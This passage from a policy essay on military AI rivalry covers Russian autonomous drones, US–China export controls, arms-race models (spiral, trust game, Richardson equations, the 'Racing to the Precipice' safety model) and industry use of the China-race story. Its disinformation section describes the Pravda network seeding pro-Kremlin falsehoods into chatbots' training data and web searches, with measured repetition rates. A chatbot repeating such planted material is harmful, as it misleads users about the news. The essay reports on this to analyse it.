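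A state that fears falling behind has reasons to hand more decisions to machines. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that governments unsure whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack have the strongest incentive to automate them. If American sensors and missiles improve faster than Russian ones, Russian leaders will have less time to decide and more reason to arrange retaliation in advance. The same argument applies to drones, since autonomy is more useful to an army that keeps losing its radio links. But the weaker state is likely to have worse sensors and software, so its machines will make more mistakes. Soviet leaders kept a crew in the bunker of Perimeter, their nuclear retaliation system, which suggests that even badly frightened governments may stop short of full automation.

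### Disinformation and chatbots

AI has allowed Russian propagandists to write more, but there is little evidence that it has made them more convincing. Researchers at Clemson University found that a Russian-backed site posing as an American news outlet published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using OpenAI's models in 2023. In a survey experiment, American readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Faked video has had less success. In March 2022 hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a deepfake of Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude, and Zelensky quickly released a real video denying it.

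A newer method targets chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few readers but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Developers may collect these articles as training data, and a chatbot that searches the web may find them when a user asks about the news.

In early 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on fifteen false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in about 33 per cent of their answers. A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later that year tested four chatbots and found a rate of only 5 per cent, while 8 per cent of answers cited the network's sites. NewsGuard's figure was higher partly because some of its questions assumed that the false story was true. The Harvard study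 found that chatbots mostly cited the network on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered, which suggests that the cause was a lack of reliable coverage more than successful manipulation of the models. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the current rate may be quite different.

Even a rate of 5 per cent could mislead many people, given how many now ask chatbots about the news. But neither study measured whether anyone changed their mind, and a false story in a chatbot's answer is very unlikely to start a war on its own. Such a story would matter most in a crisis, when officials have little time to check what they read.

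### What Russia, China, Iran and North Korea teach one another

The war has also given Russia something to trade. Iran supplied it with Shahed drones and the expertise to make them, and Russian engineers improved their navigation and resistance to jamming. Bondar reports that by 2026 Iran was apparently using Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russian and Chinese officials discussed the military use of AI in February 2024. The four countries also help one another evade sanctions, and Iran has used some of what it learned from the war in weapons for the Houthis and Hezbollah.

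Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. They include the war in Ukraine because only one side is a great power. In their model of the indirect effects,

risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 would mean that smaller wars don't change the danger, and a higher figure would mean that they increase it. The paper doesn't estimate the figure. According to the paper, it is "close to certain" that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but "genuinely open" whether this makes a great-power war more likely.

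That caution is justified. If AI favours the attacker, its spread could tempt governments to strike early. But in Ukraine, defenders using cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks. If Chinese officers draw the same lesson, an invasion of Taiwan may look harder to them. The Cold War record is also mildly reassuring, because the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that this restraint would last in faster, more automated wars.

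### Russia's AI strategy and its dependence on China

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and doesn't aim for Russia to match them. Russian developers mostly adapt foreign open models, such as the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy to run until 2036, according to Vedomosti's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026). Kommersant reported that he also said Russian models must learn Russian values, and that he described this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking".

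The armed forces and security services have a large influence on Russia's AI strategy. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. A draft law published in March would require civilian AI systems to meet state rules but would exempt military and security uses.

Putin wants defence to rely only on Russian AI, but Russian drones still rely heavily on foreign components. Bondar examined 705 components relevant to AI that Ukraine had recovered from Russian drones. American companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies had made less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. That figure is not directly comparable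 with Bondar's, because it covers a wider range of electronics and Bondar counts parts by their maker's home country, not by the route they took. Many American chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong.

China could therefore seriously harm Russia's drone industry by enforcing American export controls, though it has no obvious reason to. It also provides Russia with computing services and research partners, and needs much less from Russia in return. Critics can fairly hold this trade against China as well.

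### The replies

Ukraine also builds autonomous weapons, and it may have used them first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the country was testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that decided together when to strike a Russian position.

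This shows that Russia is not alone in crossing a line, but the two countries have tested their weapons on different targets. The Ukrainian attacks in these accounts were on soldiers, while local officials say Russia tested its drones on petrol stations and recruitment centres in a city. Ukraine is also defending itself against an invasion.

Another reply is that Russia lacks the chips and people to do much more. Many of its programmers left after the invasion. Russia hopes by 2030 to make 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Its AI strategy aims for one exaflop of computing capacity by the same year, equal to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision usual in AI. Even if the target is measured in the high-precision arithmetic used in science, Russia would need only about 30,000 H100s,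 well under half the capacity of the Chinese data centre at Horinger.

These shortages rule out Russian superintelligence for now, but they do little to limit Russia's drones. An Nvidia Jetson costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers sell it in Russia even though Nvidia does not.

The most persuasive reply is that Russia would be almost as dangerous without AI. It invaded Ukraine in 2022 with hardly any AI, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days. CIA director William Burns later said there had been a genuine risk of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon that autumn, when its troops were retreating. Drones that choose their own targets did not contribute to that risk.

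### Russia on the five tests

Of the three countries, Russia has the worst record on force and coercion. It has used AI-guided weapons throughout its war of conquest in Ukraine, and has probably killed civilians with an autonomous weapon. Neither the American operations in Iran nor China's pressure on Taiwan is comparable in scale.

Russia has also driven other countries' military build-ups more clearly than China or the United States has. NATO's members named Russia as a long-term threat when they agreed in June 2025 to raise spending on defence and security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, although Trump had also been pressing them to spend more. Ukraine built its drone industry to survive Russia's invasion. But these countries are reacting mainly to Russian troops and missiles, and only a little to Russian AI.

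The drones that entered Poland illustrate the risk of accidents. Many European officials thought Russia had sent them deliberately to test NATO, while Belarus said jamming had led them astray. A drone that doesn't receive commands in flight makes such an incident harder to resolve, because its operators can't turn it back when it crosses the wrong border. Russia also improves its weapons in combat, which adds to the risk because its engineers discover faults while the weapons are in use.

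Russian AI gives the United States little reason to strike first. There is no evidence that it can find American submarines, and Perimeter and Poseidon are meant for retaliation. The main exception is AI-enabled electronic warfare against satellites. If Russia interfered with the satellites that warn of missile launches, American commanders might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Russian officials have also argued for as few restrictions on autonomous weapons as possible, whereas China has at least called for limits on fully autonomous ones.

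If Russia withdrew from Ukraine, the war would end and Russia would stop testing its drones on Ukrainian cities, even if the United States and China changed nothing. Russia would still have its nuclear weapons, and Iran and North Korea would keep what they have learned.

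## The case that the rivalry itself is to blame

Each of the three governments says it was responding to an earlier step by a rival. American officials said this of the Third Offset, for example, and Putin said it of Poseidon. Some theorists conclude that looking for a culprit is a mistake. They argue that states that want only safety can still drive each other into a race, because none can be sure what the others want.

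### Fear or ambition

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out this argument, along with its main competitor, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, a state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour sees the weapons but not the fear, and arms too. The first state assumes its neighbour knows the weapons are defensive, so it takes the response as a sign of aggression and arms further. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that European governments had armed to feel secure but had frightened one another instead.

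In the deterrence model, trouble begins with a state that wants something and is looking for weakness in others. If they give way over a small matter, it expects them to give way over a larger one. Jervis thought the spiral model fit the years before 1914 and the deterrence model fit the 1930s, when concessions encouraged Hitler. Historians still argue about the earlier case. Fritz Fischer claimed in 1961 that German leaders had knowingly risked a war to become a world power. If he was right, even the standard example of a spiral was partly caused by an aggressor.

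The two models call for opposite policies. Suppose the United States lifts some of its chip controls. If Chinese leaders are mainly afraid, they will feel less need to hurry, but if they are mainly ambitious, they will use the chips to build faster. A government that picks the wrong model makes matters worse, and the right choice depends on what the other side wants, which is usually what the government knows least about.

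### A game of trust

A simple game shows how suspicion alone can start a race. Two states each choose whether to race for a powerful military AI or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that restrains itself alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p > p + 2, which means p must exceed 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent should therefore race, even though it would much prefer mutual restraint.

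The suspicion doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose both governments are peaceful, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor that will race whatever happens. That leaves a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back, which is just enough for each to hold back too. But even a peaceful rival might race out of distrust. If each government thinks a peaceful rival would hold back nine times in ten, the overall chance of restraint falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, and both race. To each of these peaceful states, the other's racing then looks like proof that it was an aggressor.

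If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. More trust cannot solve this, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race. The two states would need inspections and penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In the trust game, reassurance can be enough, because neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint once they have reached it.

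Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust game. They agree with the usual assumption of people who want the United States to race, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes winning alone worth far less than it seems. A technology that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. A rival might go to war to stop it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman assign a value of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to racing together and 0 to restraining alone. (Their table matches their text only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains itself is above 1/9.

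Elsewhere in the paper, the required level of trust is much higher. In one example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A state that cares only about survival would then race, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and tyranny, which partly explains why this threshold is so far above 1/9. But nobody has measured any of these values, so we cannot work out how much trust the contest needs just by calling it a trust game.

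Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about the remedy. A superintelligence project would need huge amounts of electricity and hardware, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding one. This doesn't help with drones, because an inspector who looks at a foam aircraft with a small computer inside can't easily tell whether its software requires a human decision.

### Richardson's equations

The trust game covers a single choice, whereas arms races go on for years. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, described how two states' levels of armament, x and y, change over time:

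dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states are arming. The terms ky and lx represent each state's reaction to the other's weapons. The terms −ax and −by represent how much cost slows each state's arming, an effect that increases with the size of its own arsenal. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

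The arsenals settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the drag of cost outweighs the two states' reactions to each other. That level is

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

In the following cases a and b are 1, and h is 10.

| Case | k | l | g | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| First state is hostile | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
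| First state is highly reactive | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| First state then calms down | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Second state calms down instead | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 70 | 24 |

When the first state becomes hostile, the second doubles its arsenal even though its own aims haven't changed. The first state's hostility causes the whole increase on both sides, but someone who looked only at the weapons might blame both states because both are arming. The arsenals level off instead of growing without limit.

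The runaway in the third case happens with no hostility beyond the original 10. If we count time in years, both arsenals eventually grow by about 12.5 per cent a year, which is above the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with an arms race. Although the first state reacts five times as strongly as the second, either can stop the runaway by cutting its own reaction by 60 per cent, as the last two rows show. The condition for a runaway depends on k multiplied by l, so it makes no sense to blame the result on one state's reaction alone.

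A third state makes stability harder. If three moderate states each react to both of the others, then at equal levels their reactions exactly cancel the restraining effect of cost, and each adds 10 to its arsenal every year without end. But China and Russia are partners and don't mainly arm against each other. If they react only to the United States, the arsenals settle again, at 40 for the United States and 30 each for the other two. On these numbers, the partnership between Moscow and Beijing that worries American officials also removes one cause of a runaway arms race.

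Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They closely fitted the military budgets of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913, but that is only a handful of data points. Researchers who later applied them to American and Soviet budgets often found that a state's spending depended more on its own budget the previous year than on its rival's.

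Richardson's equations fit AI less well than they fit battleships. There is no agreed count to put in place of x and y, and the drag of cost works differently because a data centre, unlike a battleship, can earn money for its owner. That income makes a and b smaller, so even mild reactions could produce a runaway. Two countries might also build data centres very quickly because customers were paying for them, and an analyst using the equations could wrongly conclude that they were building out of fear of each other.

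### Racing and safety

A race can also be dangerous because competitors neglect safety in order to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At 0, it is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

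Suppose two teams know that the leader is ahead in skill by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That gives the follower a chance of about s − Δ of winning without a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The follower therefore cuts corners if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), its safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

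Close races between bitter enemies are therefore the most dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the risk and, more surprisingly, that information does too, because teams that know exactly where they stand are more willing to take risks. This doesn't contradict Katzke and Futerman's call for inspections, since the effect depends on what inspectors reveal. Evidence that a rival has kept a promise to stop is reassuring, but a leader that learns its rival is three months behind also learns how little time it can spend on safety without losing its lead.

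A later model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes in the review of nuclear analogies, combines a security dilemma with a race like that between companies seeking a patent. Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in this model too. Spending on safety can increase the risk in the model, because it can encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

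These models support arguments both for and against chip controls. Controls may widen the American lead, which gives American developers more time for safety, but they may also increase enmity. If they raised the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.5. The models also assume one finish line and one winner. If Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals keep catching up within months, losing is less disastrous and there is less reason to take risks. And a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and Hegseth's order to eliminate "blockers" in testing runs counter to that.

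### Controls and counter-controls

The export controls offer the best record for testing the spiral model, because both governments publish their measures and the dates are known.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chip-making tools | |
| 2023 | Blocks the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Bars the American firm Micron's chips from key infrastructure; requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
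| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April to August 2025 | Blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows sales for a share of the revenue | Reportedly urges companies not to buy it |
| September to November 2025 | Extends controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then suspends the change | Extends controls on rare earths, then suspends the change |
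| October 2026 | Orders civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | Proposes controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of advanced chips | Threatens countermeasures |

The American controls expanded "in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster puts it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after complaints from industry and allies. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

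On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three involve AI, and most of the others involve solar power. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's core data and of AI that writes malicious code. It would restrict any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. But it exempts technology that is already public, so Moonshot could keep giving away Kimi K3. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites.

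The American rule of 16 November closed a gap in the earlier controls, which restricted shipments of chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips elsewhere. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Only about 760 of Nvidia's H100s would reach it. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on.

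China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### Reaction or prior intent

Two governments that were each following their own plans would also produce the alternating dates in the table, so the order alone doesn't show that each measure was a response to the one before. A measure is more likely to be a reaction if it came soon after a rival's, was aimed at that rival and had not been planned earlier. The best evidence is what a state does when its rival backs down, since a state that was only reacting should then back down too.

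China's controls on minerals pass these tests. The December 2024 ban came one day after the American restrictions on memory and applied only to the United States. China suspended it in November 2025 as part of the truce in which Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Chinese officials must have prepared the ban in advance to announce it so quickly, but they seem to have saved it for retaliation.

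China's drive to make advanced chips is different because the state already intended to depend less on foreign suppliers before the October 2022 controls. It had set up its main chip investment fund in 2014. The controls probably increased the urgency. In 2024 the government launched a third round worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together.

When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying it. This looks like prior intent, because a government that only wanted to end a shortage would have welcomed the chips. But a government that had learned Washington could cut off the supply at any time might also react this way. Richardson's equations miss this kind of reaction because they represent the rival only by its present level of arms, not its past behaviour. If fear outlasts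 the controls that caused it, lifting them will ease the rivalry less than the spiral model suggests.

Observers disagree about what caused the October 2026 draft. China's commerce ministry called it a routine revision of a list that dates from 2001 and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan's Associated Press report, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thought it could be a response to Western restrictions. The report also mentions a possible provocation, the US Commerce Department's request in June that Anthropic bar foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department later lifted the restriction.

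Another suggested cause is the attempted sale of Manus, which had developed a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. They blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the commerce ministry had also discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu well before the draft appeared.

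The Manus case seems the better explanation, because the draft is mainly about ownership and control of Chinese technology leaving the country. China may also have imitated the United States, since the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and its exemption for open models both resemble the controls on model weights in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The United States formally repealed most of that rule in November 2026, a month after China proposed something similar. States can evidently copy each other's restrictions without being provoked by them, and neither of Jervis's models covers this.

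The American rule of November had older and mostly domestic origins, although its timing makes it look even more like retaliation. It appeared a month after China's draft, and Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had warned that Washington might soon hit back at the draft, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). But a bill to restrict remote access dated from 2025 and had passed the House. Since 2024, American officials had also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

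ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also describes a quarrel inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern about the rivalry had held the restrictions back. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It said the rule was meant to prevent circumvention of existing controls and did not mention the Chinese draft.

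Chinese leaders don't seem to have taken the rule as a sign of implacable hostility either. Two days after the commerce ministry's threat, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing blamed the new restrictions partly on divisions within the American government, but she warned of a "spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the chip disputes remained unresolved. China could also retaliate easily by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire at the end of November.

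The record therefore shows partly a spiral of retaliation and partly coincidence. Beijing restricts mineral exports in response to American measures, but lobbying, scandals and older plans explain much of the rest. The two governments have also paused several times, which they could not have done if the escalation were beyond their control. Even a real spiral of export controls is a trade dispute, connected to war only indirectly and mostly through Taiwan. If Chinese companies stop using chips made there, China would have less to lose from an invasion.

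### The objection that spirals excuse aggressors

Critics of the spiral model think it excuses aggressors, who can always claim that they acted out of fear. If other states believe the claim, they will offer reassurance when they should be preparing to resist. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that states that want only security have little reason to fear one another, so a serious arms race usually means that at least one state wants more than that.

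Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest test of whether rivalry is to blame. John Mearsheimer, who treats all great powers as expansionist, still blames the war mainly on NATO's growth towards Russia's borders. But Putin argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Russia has since declared large parts of Ukraine to be its own territory. Neither step was needed to keep NATO away. Finland provides even stronger evidence against Mearsheimer's explanation. When it joined NATO in 2023, it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. A government terrified of a NATO attack would have reinforced that border, but Russia moved troops from there to Ukraine.

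Defenders of the spiral model can reply that explaining a state's fear does not mean approving of how the state acts on it. A state can also be both greedy and afraid, which Richardson's equations allow for because g and k can both be large. China's claim to Taiwan is an ambition, but its fear of losing the ability to retaliate after an American attack may be sincere. A policy that dealt with only the ambition or only the fear would fail.

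The deterrence model is just as easy to abuse. Any government that wants more weapons can compare its rival to Hitler. The American missile build-up of around 1960 followed the deterrence model, but the Soviet lead it was meant to counter did not exist.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, has suggested a way to tell frightened states from aggressive ones. A state that wants only safety can show it by taking a step that would do too much damage to an aggressor's plans. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. No leader planning to invade West Germany would have given up those tanks, so Western governments had good reason to believe him.

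Most recent promises about AI are too easy to make to show that a state is peaceful. An aggressor could agree to an AI dialogue as easily as a peaceful state could. It would be stronger evidence if China reduced the forces it would need to land on Taiwan, or if the United States gave up the space-based part of Golden Dome. Neither is likely soon, partly because each step would be risky if the other side did turn out to be an aggressor.

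### How much the rivalry explains

The rivalry explains some build-ups better than the character of any one state does, but the export controls suggest that governments react to each other less than they claim. The rivalry explains haste better than it explains build-ups. Hegseth's memo cites an arms race to justify less testing, and the model of racing developers shows why even a careful leader might cut corners when a hostile rival is close behind. Prestige may add to the pressure. Hatz reports that Barnhart's study of the American and Soviet space race found that prestige was an important motive and identified possible parallels in AI.

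Rivalry also makes it harder to agree on shared limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. An American proposal to limit AI would meet the same suspicion in Beijing if it left the United States with seven times as much computing power as China. Boudreaux and colleagues think nuclear powers were able to agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

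The rivalry does not explain the use of force well. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with drones because Putin ordered an invasion, not because Washington and Beijing distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could frighten a state into attacking before its rival finished, but this depends on how decisive the technology would be.

Even if the rivalry is to blame, the governments in it still bear some responsibility. In the trust game, a state that restrains itself alone may suffer for it, so it has some excuse for racing. In Richardson's runaway, by contrast, either state could have controlled the build-up by reacting less. The United States has the most room to do so because of its large lead in computing power. China could easily ease American fears by answering the Pentagon's calls.

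## How far the race rests on what each side believes about the other

Two peaceful states can start a race out of suspicion alone, so it matters a lot whether the suspicion is correct. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, thinks the main American suspicion is wrong. He calls the story of a race between the United States and China for a decisive lead in AI a "dangerous fiction", because governments that believe it may act in ways that make it true.

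A sceptic about the race may be claiming that there is nothing to win, that American companies have exaggerated the contest for their own benefit, or that China isn't trying to win it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Whether there is anything to win

Arbel and Tokson think that an AI race has no finish line because knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. A leader's success also shows its rivals what works. Before OpenAI released o1, its competitors did not know whether letting a model reason for longer would work on a large scale. Afterwards they could invest in it with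 confidence. The contest also shifted from chips, where Chinese developers are weak, to algorithms, where they are strong. If this is right, faster American development also speeds up China's.

The argument applies better to commercial products than to secret government projects. OpenAI had to release o1 to earn money from it, but a government could keep its results secret. Arbel and Tokson reply that spies would gain access, because AI companies protect their models less well than governments protect nuclear secrets. That may be true, but a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States.

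Arbel and Tokson also consider whether AI that improves itself could let the leader pull away for good. They doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and because followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. These are good reasons to think a lead would be temporary, but it could still be dangerous, because a government might do something rash while it lasted. Even a short lag could mean a large gap in capability. Suppose both sides' AI improves exponentially and the follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable.

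### Who gains from the story

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. They find that companies have invoked China to win military contracts, resist regulation and influence export controls. One of the co-authors describes the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

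Some of the claims were very doubtful. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Public estimates of military AI spending in 2020 suggest roughly the reverse. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022.

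Companies used the same argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan and cited it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

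Anthropic argued that the United States had to stop selling advanced chips to China in order to win the race, while Nvidia argued that it would win by selling them. Since both companies appealed to winning, that goal is little help in deciding whether to sell the chips.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. The study is better evidence of how companies used the race as an argument than of how much difference the argument made, since the senators may already have agreed with the witnesses. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models. In 2025, advertisements invoked China in support of a ten-year ban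 on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to one.

Companies did not invent the rivalry. The Pentagon's Third Offset strategy dates from 2014, and American alarm about Chinese AI grew after China published its AI plan in 2017. Nvidia lost a large market because of the October 2022 chip controls, which owed more to officials and researchers who feared that China might reach AGI first than to companies. Some of those researchers worked at CSET and RAND. The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded both organisations.

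### One model, two conclusions

Beliefs about the race are also hard to correct, because each government can fit the same event into its own story. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. American officials took its success as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua's website presented it as proof that they had failed. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price. Users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were proud of DeepSeek, but some engineers among them noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

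Liu and Widder think talk of a race helps create the evidence for it. In their account, officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, and later cite those measures as proof of the race. This is plausible, but comparing texts can't show how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

A little direct evidence suggests that the story has done harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening declaration of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it describes the effect the sceptics predict.

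### Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

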